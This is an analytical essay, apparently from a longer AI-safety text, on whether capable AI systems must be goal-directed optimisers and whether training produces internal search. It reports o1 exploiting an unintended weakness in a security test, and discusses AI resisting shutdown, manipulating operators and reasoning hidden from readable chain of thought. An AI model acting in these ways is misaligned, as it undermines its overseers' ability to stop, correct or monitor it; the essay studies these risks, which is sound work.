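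Yudkowsky and Soares restate the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with more emphasis on training. They argue that when developers reward an AI for succeeding at many hard problems, they also reward the habit of persisting until it succeeds, and the AI ends up behaving as though it wants things. One of their examples is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to obtain a secret file from a server. The server had failed to start because of a fault, so the model found a different weakness in the test system, started the server itself and had it print the file. The example illustrates the argument about persistence but offers little support for the part about unintended goals, because the testers had asked for the file.

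A later review of Soares's essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting. It adds that investors complain that AI doesn't pursue long projects on its own, while people worried about risk are relieved, so any progress for investors is bad news for the other group. The review gives three ways in which disaster might still not follow. An AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its long-term wants when they conflict. Developers might build those long-term wants so that they never make betrayal look attractive, though the reviewer is sceptical about doing this in practice. Or developers could keep people in the loop and not build systems that finish long projects alone.

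The disagreement about shutdown is largely over whether persistence can be selective. In notes on an earlier debate, Soares compared a plan that works to a laser beam that must stay on target through fog and mirrors. We would like the plan to correct for every disturbance except people's deliberate attempts to stop or change it, which he considers a very unnatural requirement. Yet a builder who works round storms, strikes and late deliveries will usually stop when the client cancels the job. The builder has other reasons to stop, such as the law and the prospect of not being paid, so the example shows only that competence at long projects doesn't by itself rule out stopping on request.

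### Whether the danger lies in the plan

Soares wrote about systems that act, but Yudkowsky had argued two years earlier that a system that only writes plans could be dangerous too. In the transcript of his September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky uses "search" very broadly, for anything that finds actions whose results score highly. Even a cat qualifies, since it catches the mouse wherever the mouse starts. Much of the cat's brain may only be looking up patterns that earlier successes and failures have adjusted, and he accepts that an observer might not find a search there. His use of "search" is therefore closer to behavioural optimisation than to explicit optimisation.

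To argue that the danger doesn't depend on a scheming mind, Yudkowsky imagines a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but its outputs might still kill the people around it if killing them would result in more paperclips. He concludes that the danger comes from a strong, effective search, and that the details of how the search works matter much less.

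Soares summarised the point as "If a plan is good enough to work, it's pretty consequentialist in practice", where consequentialist means directed at a result. He asks the reader to imagine written instructions for founding a company that make almost anyone who follows them rich. They would have to include ways to recognise and beat competitors, and to recover when something goes wrong. The instructions would be powerful whoever or whatever wrote them, and similar ones could serve a quite different end. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a similar point, attributing the problem to the difficulty of the search itself. The problem therefore arises both for an AI that acts and for one that only outputs plans.

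Ngo wanted to distinguish a system that reasons about goals from one that has them. He described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan, and supposed that people give it only imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a coherent design and that it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he thought training might not produce a planner that cares only about imaginary situations. He also thought the planner would become the dangerous kind of system, without any internal change, if somebody fed it a description of the real world.

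The second doubt supports Ngo's distinction as much as it undermines it. If the same planner is fairly safe with one input and dangerous with another, the danger depends partly on what people give it and what they do with the result. The planner runs a strong search in both cases without needing a goal of its own.

Ngo also suggested that training might produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He thinks the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find, so a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is perfectly safe, though useless.

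Yudkowsky does not claim that hard tasks strictly require an optimiser. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI able to solve these tasks "will need" a very general search, he objected: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He was predicting what people would build first, based on the overlap between the skills involved. In his analogy, a system could in principle drive red cars and be unable to drive blue ones, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will be able to drive blue cars too. In Shah (2022), Rohin Shah likewise summarises the argument in terms of the simplest way to get world-changing plans. This version of the argument therefore depends on which systems training finds most easily, and analysing the tasks alone can't settle it.

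### Design and navigation

Soares's four steps fit tasks that resemble navigation, where the world changes while the system is acting. Much expert work is design, in which the system produces a proof, a molecule or a circuit and then stops. It isn't obvious that producing a proof requires a system that persists through obstacles.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this for formal mathematics. He thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent. It might be a network that had memorised a huge number of shallow proof patterns, with its search directed by an outer program like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. The outer program would contain an explicit optimiser, but its goal would extend no further than finding the proof. He expected science to be harder to separate from agency. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, and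 choosing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose result would tell those hypotheses apart.

The sharpest test case in the debate was nanotechnology. Ngo asked how designing tiny machines differs from predicting protein shapes, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did without any sign of agency. Yudkowsky said the answer could matter a good deal to him, because if the two problems were not different in kind, people could perhaps design the machines with a successor to AlphaFold that was just as safe. He didn't believe this, but was not sure he could explain how he knew.

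*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had already met several grand challenges, including chess, with much less generality than people had expected to be necessary. Yudkowsky's counterexample is human evolution. Our ancestors were never selected for building nuclear power stations, but selection for making hand-axes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could build them. This shows that a general ability can extend far beyond the tasks that produced it, but not that each of those tasks needs a general ability. The chess programs are some evidence that they don't all need one.

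The doubt about design narrows the argument but does not defeat it. Advanced capability, as defined earlier, covers most cognitive tasks, and many of them are not pure design. A system that draws an excellent machine but cannot cope when the workshop builds it wrongly does not have advanced capability. People could handle the workshop themselves and use many narrow tools for the design work, as Drexler suggests, but the persistence would then come from the people.

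### General intelligence as a planning algorithm

The alignment writer Thane Ruthenis makes a stronger claim about mechanism. In 2023 he argued that general intelligence is a particular planning algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. It needs two abilities:

- The system must be able to build a model of any environment, including environments it has never met. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough memory.
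- It must be able to take any model it has built and use it to plan.

Ruthenis gives the example of a person who hears the rules of a new game and works out some tactics before playing. He contrasts this with an animal that learns about a new fruit by eating it. He thinks general intelligence and goal-directedness can't be separated, because every use of the planning algorithm requires an objective, much as a route-finder requires a destination. But he thinks the objective can change from one use to the next, since the algorithm accepts any goal.

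In the terms used here, Ruthenis claims that advanced capability requires an explicit optimiser with general-purpose search. He argues that an agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to use simplified models of that world. The rules of chemistry look nothing like those of politics, and an agent can't know beforehand what sort of simplification it will need next. He concludes that it must be able to model anything and plan with those models.

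One critic replied that computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that researchers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways. The critic said that fully general planners had not brought correspondingly large gains. Ruthenis answered that the hard part is planning with concepts that the system has worked out for itself. That may be right, but the argument then depends on an ability that, unlike Turing-completeness, has no exact definition.

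Another reader accepted a threshold but doubted that it mattered so much, and compared intelligence to a geometric series. If each term is r times the one before, the sum is

a + ar + ar² + … = a ÷ (1 − r).

The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. The threshold at 1 is sharp, but the sum grows a lot before r reaches it. If intelligence works like this, a system could become extremely capable without ever having the complete algorithm.

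Ruthenis weakens the claim that a planner is necessary when he discusses language models. He believed in 2023 that they had no general planner, only an enormous tree of learned problem-solving modules that adapt to each prompt in fixed ways. He allowed that a large enough tree would amount to full general intelligence, but suspected that this would be an extremely inefficient way to achieve it. He also admitted that it is very hard to tell from outside whether a system has a weak general planner or a very large stock of modules. His evidence comes mostly from how people think, and people inherit many of their concepts from others instead of working them out alone. This leaves the weaker claim that, once tasks are varied enough, building one planner is more efficient than adding more and more modules.

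### Which optimiser the argument reaches

The argument is strongest for the behavioural sense of "optimiser". Anything that reliably completes long tasks full of unforeseen obstacles must keep returning to its target, and none of the critics described a system that completes such tasks without doing this. They dispute what must have this ability. It could be the model, a program that calls the model in a loop, or a manager who asks the model for advice every morning. Only the first two are options if AI is to have advanced capability without people steering it, and the argument doesn't favour either.

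The case for an explicit optimiser is weaker. Learned rules can handle a bankrupt supplier if the system has seen many bankruptcies, or even if it has only seen many late deliveries and the same response works. If the system overcomes an obstacle unlike anything in its experience, its success is harder to explain without some comparison of alternatives, which is what Newell and Simon would have expected. So a system that can do the most unfamiliar tasks probably runs an explicit search somewhere. But nobody in the debate showed how unfamiliar a problem must be before learned rules fail, and we can't tell which method a system used by watching it succeed.

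The argument does not imply that the system needs a lasting goal. The system has to keep a target only until the task is finished, and can then take up another task with a different target, as Ruthenis's planner does. The difference between a task's goal and a lasting one is large for an hour-long task, but it shrinks as tasks get longer, because an AI that spends ten years on one project pursues the same target for ten years, whether or not it would care about the project afterwards. Even then, it would matter a great deal whether the target was in a written instruction, which the company could edit, or in the model's parameters, where the company might not be able to find it.

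## The case that training produces search inside the model

Even if searching is the best way to do hard tasks, a trained network will search only if gradient descent produces a network that does. Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect that gradient descent often will, one about the variety of tasks and one about storage. They presented both as theory, because they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

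### Why variety favours search

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that good performance always takes some minimum amount of optimisation, which they measure in bits, as Yudkowsky does. Training can provide this optimisation in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can provide it later by searching when it is given a problem. Noughts and crosses needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. But a tuned rule has to suit every problem the network might face, while a search only has to find a good answer to the current one. Search therefore has a greater advantage when the problems are more varied.

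They express the idea in a toy model. Suppose a network will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits of optimisation to spend. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x), and training spreads whatever is left evenly over the N situations as tuning. Training then settles on the x that gives each situation the largest total:

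x* = argmax [(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x], where f(x) cannot exceed P.

If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², a function made up for illustration, the best choice with 10 situations is x = 5, which raises the total per situation from 1,000 bits to only 1,002.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is x = 50, which raises the total from 100 bits to 125. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to put all of P into the search, which gives 100 bits per situation, compared with 10 from tuning alone.

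The model depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, pointed out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, did well on many tasks with a single prediction policy. If situations have a lot in common, tuning for one also helps with the others, and the effective N is much smaller than it looks. Another commenter observed that search works in new situations only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good that would be. A chess program gets the rules from its programmers, but a network that acts in the real world would have to learn all of this before its search was much use.

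### The compression argument

The argument about storage does not need N to be large. It has four steps:

1. Some tasks require a complex policy, with different behaviour in many different circumstances.
2. Training tends to favour compact networks over complicated ones.
3. A search is a compact way to produce complex behaviour, because the network stores a method for finding good actions and not the actions themselves.
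4. So, other things being equal, training tends to favour networks that search.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. If the maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. Training on one maze could therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, if the training favours short descriptions strongly enough.

Road routes show how much space search can save. Suppose a table lists the next town to drive to for every starting point and destination in a region of 1,000 towns. It needs 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries. A map of the region might have about 3,000 roads. Storing two towns and a length for each road takes 9,000 numbers, plus a short search program. The map takes less than a hundredth of the space, but a search may have to examine up to 1,000 towns to answer a single query, while the table needs one look-up for each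 step of the journey.

If the number of towns doubles to 2,000, the table grows to 2,000 × 1,999 = 3,998,000 entries, about four times as many. If the number of roads per town stays the same, the map only doubles, to about 6,000 roads. The longest search also doubles, to 2,000 towns. As the region grows, the map saves more space, but each search takes longer.

Training also can't fill in table entries it has no evidence for. Ruthenis argued in comments on a later essay that this limit creates direct pressure towards general methods, at least where failing at an unfamiliar problem is fatal.

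However, the comparison leaves out short rules that are neither a table nor a search. On a perfect grid of streets, "drive towards the destination" always works and takes less space than a search program. Compression favours any program that exploits a regularity, and search is the most compact option only where no simpler rule works.

### What helps and what hinders

Hubinger and colleagues also list features of the task and of the training method that should make mesa-optimisers more or less likely:

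| Feature | Expected effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks with many branching choices | Favours | A search adapts to each new case at once |
| Tasks that involve predicting people | Favours | People optimise, and a network could reuse whatever it learns about how they do it |
| A bias towards simple networks | Favours | A search compresses a complex policy |
| A design that can express many algorithms | Favours | Training has more chance of finding a search |
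| Memory carried from step to step | Favours | The network gets more time and can store intermediate results |
| An information funnel, such as DNA, between what selection acts on and the finished system | Favours | A short code has to specify the whole system |
| Narrow tasks | Hinders | Tuned heuristics are enough |
| A penalty on computing time | Hinders | It pays to work out answers during training |
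| Training by small improvements | May hinder | Half a search procedure may bring no benefit |
| A search that programmers supply | Hinders | Less optimisation is left for the network to do |

Increasing a network's size can make search either more or less likely to emerge. A larger network can express more algorithms, but it is also under less pressure to compress what it knows.

The claim about predicting people matters for language models because people wrote most of what those models learn to predict. One commenter doubted the claim, arguing that a system able to reason about photosynthesis can't use the same machinery to photosynthesise, but allowed that optimisation might be different because it is so generic. That seems right, since predicting a chess player's move takes nearly the same calculation as choosing one's own.

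### Compact solutions and parameter space

Step 2 of the compression argument needs an explanation, because gradient descent does not measure how compact a network is. The alignment researcher John Wentworth offers one in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). If a policy needs only a few of a network's parameters, the rest can take any value without changing the behaviour. Many settings of the parameters then produce the same policy, so training is more likely to find one of them.

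Suppose a tiny network has 20 parameters, each with ten possible values. If a policy requires particular values for 5 of them, the other 15 are free, so 10¹⁵ settings produce it, compared with 10¹² for a policy that requires particular values for 8. The more compact policy fills a thousand times as much of parameter space.

Ivan Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the compression argument. Vendrov thinks real training favours networks whose parameters have a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), rather than networks with short descriptions. A small norm doesn't imply a short description. A thousand different numbers, all close to 0.01, have a norm of about 0.3, while a single 1 followed by 999 zeros has a norm of 1 but is far easier to describe.

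Vendrov also argued that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by a factor of 10 to 100. He said they managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that half the parameters is already an enormous amount of freedom. The freedom may also lie in combinations of parameters, in which case engineers couldn't simply delete the unused ones. Bushnaq described then-unpublished mathematics in which networks with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions of good parameter settings. He thought this looked like a measure of complexity, though perhaps not description length. Vendrov said it would matter a great deal to his view if the two kinds of pressure turned out to be roughly equivalent.

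In another exchange, Vendrov gave a mathematical counterexample. Suppose the whole model is a single square grid of numbers, a matrix. Some simple behaviours fill more of the parameter space than any one complex behaviour, but there are so many complex behaviours that a random matrix almost certainly has one of them. The parameter-space argument therefore needs an assumption about how many complex policies perform equally well, as well as a claim about how much space each one fills.

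### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean any method of finding plans that works for a fairly broad range of goals. Many people who doubt that networks will learn to search picture one particular method, which is to make up complete plans and throw away the bad ones. Wentworth agrees that this is usually hopelessly inefficient. Search is also only one part of solving problems, which requires gathering information, building models and carrying out plans as well.

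A search procedure that takes its goal as an input can call itself on smaller problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can first call itself with San Francisco or Sacramento as the destination. Wentworth thinks this favours a procedure that accepts any goal over one with a single goal built in. A network that needs many small searches can store one reusable procedure more compactly than a separate procedure for each.

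Efficient search also needs heuristics to guide it, and these are usually specialised, but Wentworth argues that a system can generate them by relaxing constraints. It ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains and uses that solution to guide its search on the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, so a search can start with the passages that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. Someone with a crowded calendar can plan a shopping trip by finding a free hour first and then choosing a shop.

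These heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Finding a free hour first is as useful for planning a workout as for planning a meeting, and straight-line distance helps in finding a route between most pairs of towns. But a relaxed problem can mislead, as it did in the hurried search in Kingston, which relied heavily on straight-line distance.

A reader asked whether something must still generate candidates at the lowest level. Wentworth replied that generating candidates is fine once the problem is small. Most of the work lies in dividing the problem up. Ten choices with ten options each make ten billion complete plans, but if the choices can be separated into ten independent problems, only a hundred options need checking.

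If Wentworth is right, a system that has already learned many heuristics might suddenly become much more capable when it acquires the general procedure. People might also be able to change what the system pursues by changing the goal the procedure receives. Vendrov accepted that ways of generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect training to produce something like A*, a classic route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and so not to the networks behind most language models.

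### Vendrov's objection

Vendrov's main objection is that the compression argument considers a program's length but not its running time. Bogosort sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten names. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than computer time. Vendrov suspects that this preference makes search seem more natural than it is.

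Gradient descent faces different limits. In Vendrov's illustration, it adjusts a computation with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search takes up some of these resources, which the network could otherwise use for a better set of learned responses. Storage is much less limited. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at one parameter per entry it would have room for the next-step table of a region with about 418,000 towns. A network might easily be able to store the table but not have enough steps to run the search.

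Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this when they said that a penalty on computing time works against mesa-optimisers. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. A fixed limit on computation differs somewhat from a penalty, because training doesn't reward a network for leaving layers unused. The only disadvantage of a search that fits within the limit is that it takes up layers that could have done something else.

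Vendrov limits his conclusion in three ways. Gradient descent might produce control processes that represent a goal and steer towards it, as a thermostat does. It might also produce search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. And a future training method might force a network through an information bottleneck as narrow as a genome, which would restore the pressure to compress. So even if he is right about search, a trained network could still be a behavioural optimiser.

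It therefore matters how many tasks lack exploitable regularities. In the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one participant thought that a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance. Another proposed a game in which players take turns adding A or B to a string. After each turn, a standard scrambling function replaces the string with a code that has no usable pattern, and the first bit of the code after ten turns decides who wins. There are 1,024 ways to play the game, and no apparent way to judge a position except by working through them. The first participant then restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks but could not define them. The other replied that machine learning, if it counts as realistic, seems hard to do without search. Advanced AI capability includes machine learning research, so the restriction still leaves at least one relevant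 task that seems to need search.

### What counts as search

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. For Vendrov, a process is more like search the more candidates it evaluates before it returns the best one. He considers human problem-solving "not very search-like", since people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest. Wentworth instead looks at whether a process solves a broad range of problems, and he treats people as a central example of one that does.

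The standard method for solving linear equations shows the difference. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, adding the equations gives 2x = 12, so x = 6 and y = 4. The method reaches the answer without trying any wrong ones. Vendrov thought it strange to call this search and complained that Wentworth's definition would include it. Another critic said the definition also seemed to include tables of answers. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems.

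Oliver Sourbut liked Wentworth's essay but wanted to reserve the word "search" for processes that propose something and then evaluate it. On his account, someone who recognises a type of problem, recalls a method and judges that it will work has searched, even if no other method came to mind. Turner suggested "general-purpose planning" as a less misleading name, though he was not satisfied with that either.

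Under the definitions used here, Wentworth's route-finder is an explicit optimiser because it chooses among candidates, and the equation-solver is not. But worries about a system that can pursue any goal it receives do not depend on how many candidates it considers. If training produced a planner that accepted any goal and rarely considered a bad plan, Vendrov's prediction would be correct in his sense of "search", but most of Wentworth's concerns would remain.

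### What a fixed number of layers permits

The transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers. *Searching for Search* gives two reasons why this makes learned search less likely. First, the network can't take more than a fixed number of serial steps before it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. Second, the layers don't share parameters, so if a search scores candidates at twenty successive stages, training has to learn the scoring rule twenty times. This removes much of the saving that the compression argument relies on.

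A limit on serial steps is less restrictive than it sounds, because each layer can work on many parts of a problem at once. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study networks of places joined by one-way connections, which mathematicians call directed graphs. They prove that for every k ≥ 3, someone can construct a transformer with k layers that looks ahead

L = 1 + 2^(k−3) steps.

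At each move, this transformer checks whether any unvisited neighbour of its current position can lead to the target within L − 1 further steps. If one can, it moves there. Otherwise it continues with depth-first search, which follows one branch until it hits a dead end and then backs up to try another.

The reach doubles because the layers merge lists. Suppose each town has a list of every town within four roads. Combining a town's list with the lists of all the towns on it gives every town within eight roads. The first two layers set up the lists, each layer after that doubles their reach, and the last layer chooses the move. The model's reach is 5 steps with five layers, 129 with ten and 1,025 with thirteen. A route between 1,000 towns that never visits a town twice uses at most 999 roads, so thirteen layers are enough for the whole region. If the number of towns doubles, one more layer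 is enough.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Every position in the input can draw on every other. Most models that generate text let each position use only earlier ones.
- The network's width grows in proportion to the number of places, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of that number.
- The prompt lists the entire graph.
- The test is only whether the target is within reach. It does not find the shortest route, and it does not guarantee an exponentially faster search overall.
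- Somebody chooses the parameters. The theorem does not show that training would find them.

The conditions on width and on the prompt exclude many interesting problems. In chess, the places would be board positions, and no prompt could list them all. The result shows that a network with few layers can still look far ahead when the prompt lists the options, but not how far it can look when it has to work out the options as it goes.

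Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient descent can learn a search procedure that works on unseen graphs, but only for a two-layer network and ordinary depth-first search. In their proof, they fix much of the network, train the rest on relabelled copies of a single small graph, and choose the starting values carefully.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes experiments that trained small six-layer transformers to name the next step on a path through a graph of up to 41 nodes. Ordinary random graphs rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a transformer trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. A transformer trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless and long look-aheads common solved nearly every graph of the sizes tested. An analysis of its internal computation found the same kind of list-merging that Ma and Sojoudi later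 constructed.

This result supports both sides. Gradient descent produced search when nothing simpler worked, as Hubinger and colleagues would expect, but it produced shortcuts when those usually worked, as Vendrov would expect. The learned search was also limited. A transformer trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps could do 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. The researchers concluded that standard training would not give future transformers robust search. That is a large extrapolation from tiny networks trained on a single task, and some larger networks trained on games and text do look ahead.

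### How written reasoning adds steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning gets around the limit on serial steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so a thousand tokens allow a thousand successive passes. Every pass uses the same layers, so the model doesn't need to relearn a scoring rule for each stage of the search.

Ma and Sojoudi show that a two-layer transformer can carry out a complete depth-first search if it writes down every move. It uses this record to track where it has been and when to back up. On a map of 1,000 towns, the record might run to 1,998 moves, because the search travels each connection it uses at most once in each direction. A single layer would not be enough unless its capacity grew with the square of the number of towns. However, being able to write down steps doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn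 to search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that writing intermediate steps made the task easier for transformers, but they still had trouble with larger graphs.

When a model searches in this way, the explicit optimiser is the model together with its written reasoning, and a single pass through the layers doesn't have to contain a search. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as written reasoning. Any longer chain of reasoning has to go through the text, where people may be able to read it.

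*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that in models with published parameters, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has risen slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is accurate, the great improvement in OpenAI's models since GPT-4 did not come from much longer chains of hidden steps. A long serial search in one of these models would have to run mostly through its written reasoning.

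Other designs could change this. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising a whole block several times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 608,016 steps if people cannot interpret the intermediate versions, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. If people can interpret them, the bound is only 23,571. Sheffield and colleagues are more concerned about designs that pass hidden states from one token to the next throughout a long text. Such a model could reuse the same layers to run a long search without writing any of it down. It would be recurrent in the sense Vendrov meant when he accepted that recursion favours search, and his objection from limited depth would no longer apply.

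## The case that learned responses are enough

Vendrov argued that a network has plenty of room for stored responses and little for search. If so, it may rely mostly on stored responses. Beren Millidge thinks almost all modern machine learning works this way. Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes between solving each problem from scratch (direct optimisation) and learning a function from solved problems (amortised optimisation). The computation is amortised, or spread out, because training takes a lot of it but the trained function can then answer millions of questions with little more for each.

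### Two things to minimise

Direct optimisation takes a problem x and looks for the answer y with the lowest cost C, a number for how bad an answer is:

y*(x) = argmin C(y; x), over all possible answers y.

"Argmin" means the value that makes the expression after it as small as possible. The next problem needs a new calculation.

Amortised optimisation starts from a dataset of problems and their solutions, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. It looks for the parameters φ with which a function f comes closest to reproducing those solutions:

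φ* = argmin Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; φ)), over all parameter settings φ.

Here L measures how far the function's output is from the recorded solution. Training finds φ* once. After that, the answer to a new problem x is f(x; φ*), and computing it requires no minimisation.

Millidge wrote the two objectives in Bayesian notation, where the answer to a problem is a set of parameters, θ, that describes a probability distribution. A commenter found this confusing because the direct formula compared a distribution over θ alone with a joint distribution over θ and the data, and the amortised formula minimised over φ but labelled the result θ. The commenter also pointed out that direct optimisation, as Millidge describes it in words, chooses actions and doesn't update parameters. The formulas above follow the commenter's simpler version, with the problem x added to the cost.

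Programs that search through chess moves are Millidge's main example of direct optimisation, and image classifiers and language models are examples of amortised optimisation. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a follow-up by another writer, treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Some readers doubted that the distinction is very deep. One said that optimisation is really about choosing actions that steer towards outcomes, and that amortisation is just one tool for doing this. Another pointed out that a language model which always outputs its most probable next token is also computing an argmax. But the model ranks the tokens by a learned score, and it need not compute the consequences of choosing each one.

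*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general method and gives an example of how much time it saves. In the example, a network learns to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, which involves solving an optimisation problem for every image. A trained function solved a batch of 1,024 of these problems in about 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. Amos reports a 25,000-fold speed-up, though the rounded figures imply 20,000.

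Amos also describes a way to train the function without any solved examples. Training can use the cost directly:

φ* = argmin Σ C(f(xᵢ; φ); xᵢ), over all parameter settings φ.

This is the same objective that a direct optimiser would minimise. But training stores each improvement in parameters that every problem shares, whereas a direct optimiser improves one answer and keeps no record of how it got there. Millidge calls obtaining a dataset of solutions the key challenge for amortised optimisation, and this method needs no such dataset if one can calculate how good an answer is.

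### A square-root example

The square-root program from Flint's essay shows what each approach gains and loses. To find the square root of a, start with any positive guess x and keep replacing it with the average of x and a ÷ x:

new x = (x + a ÷ x) ÷ 2.

If a guess x for the square root of a is too large, a ÷ x is too small, and their average is a better guess. For a = 10,000 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 5,000.5, about 2,501 and about 1,253. After nine steps the guess is about 100.007, and after ten it is within a millionth of 100. The same rule works for every positive number. It refines a single guess rather than comparing many, but it counts as direct optimisation in Millidge's sense because it does all its computation after it is given the number.

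For an amortised version, take two solved examples, (1, 1) and (100, 10), and fit a straight line through them:

estimated root = 1 + (a − 1) ÷ 11.

This takes one step for any number, but for a = 10,000 it gives 910. It is also inaccurate between the two examples. For a = 25 it gives about 3.2, when the answer is 5.

More examples help a lot inside the range they cover. Suppose the training data contains the ten perfect squares from 1 to 100, and the function draws a straight line between each pair of neighbours. Its estimate for the root of 30 is about 5.45, close to the true value of about 5.48. But if the last line continues past 100, the estimate for 10,000 is 531, while the true root is 100. Adding examples below 100 can bring that estimate down only to 505, because the curve of true roots keeps flattening after the data stops. An example at 10,000 would fix that case, but the same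 problem then appears further out. With 10,000 as the next example after 100, and the last one, the estimate for a million is 9,100, while the true root is 1,000.

A different kind of function does much better with the original two examples. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the number, so a straight line drawn through both examples on logarithmic scales gives the exact root of every positive number, including 10,000. A learned response can therefore work far outside its training data if the function captures a regularity that continues there. But both lines fit the two examples perfectly, and the examples alone give no reason to prefer the one that works.

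Learning from solved examples can also fail when a problem has several right answers. For example, both 3 and −3 are square roots of 9. If half the examples give 3 as the answer and half give −3, the single output with the smallest average squared error is 0, which is wrong. Training the model to minimise (y² − 9)², where y is its output, would normally lead it to one of the right answers.

### How far each method can go

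Millidge thinks that current neural networks almost certainly can't generalise arbitrarily far beyond their training data, and suspects that no learned function can. A direct optimiser is limited instead by how hard the search is. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time to play extremely well, whereas one that relies only on learned responses would have to learn from millions of games. But search becomes much harder when there are very many possible actions, when chance matters or when the system can't see everything relevant. Most real situations have all of these features, so Millidge expects advanced AI to rely mostly on learned responses.

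Millidge also argues that a better fit to the data doesn't always mean a better answer. Some people had suggested asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. The training data contains no such textbook, but it does contain plenty of human speculation about the future. A model that predicted human writing more accurately would therefore produce more convincing human speculation. This argument is strong for models that only imitate text, but it applies less to models also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success whether or not any person has succeeded in the same way.

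### Skills that no individual worked out

Human culture offers some support for the view that learned responses are enough. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Fuegians of southern South America made arrows in 14 steps, with seven tools and six materials. No single person invented the process. Each generation copied its elders, and improvements accumulated over a long time. An arrow-maker could benefit from these improvements without searching for a better design.

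Copying can also be more reliable than thinking a problem through. Another of Henrich's cases is manioc, a South American root crop that contains a slow poison. The traditional preparation is laborious but makes it safe. Somebody who boiled the root instead would notice nothing wrong at first and might conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. The illness would come years later, too late for that person to connect it with the change. Selection over generations can produce the right method even when no one person's experiments last long enough to find it.

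In a discussion about whether networks learn to search, one participant used this sort of evidence to argue that search is not what sets humans apart. In this view, humans succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate, not because individuals are especially good at thinking. An opponent agreed that culture matters but gave steam engines and printing presses as counterexamples. The opponent argued that learned rules could produce a steam engine only after long trial and error, whereas people built one without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers.

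The steam engine is good evidence that deliberate design can achieve things that copying can't in the same time. Its inventors inherited pumps, pistons and metalworking from their culture, which made their search much shorter, but they still had to work out how the parts would behave together in a machine nobody had seen. This evidence is less decisive for AI, because it depends partly on selection being slow. Training can run through more trials in a day than a craft tradition does in centuries, if a computer can tell which trials succeeded.

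### Whether a good predictor needs a goal

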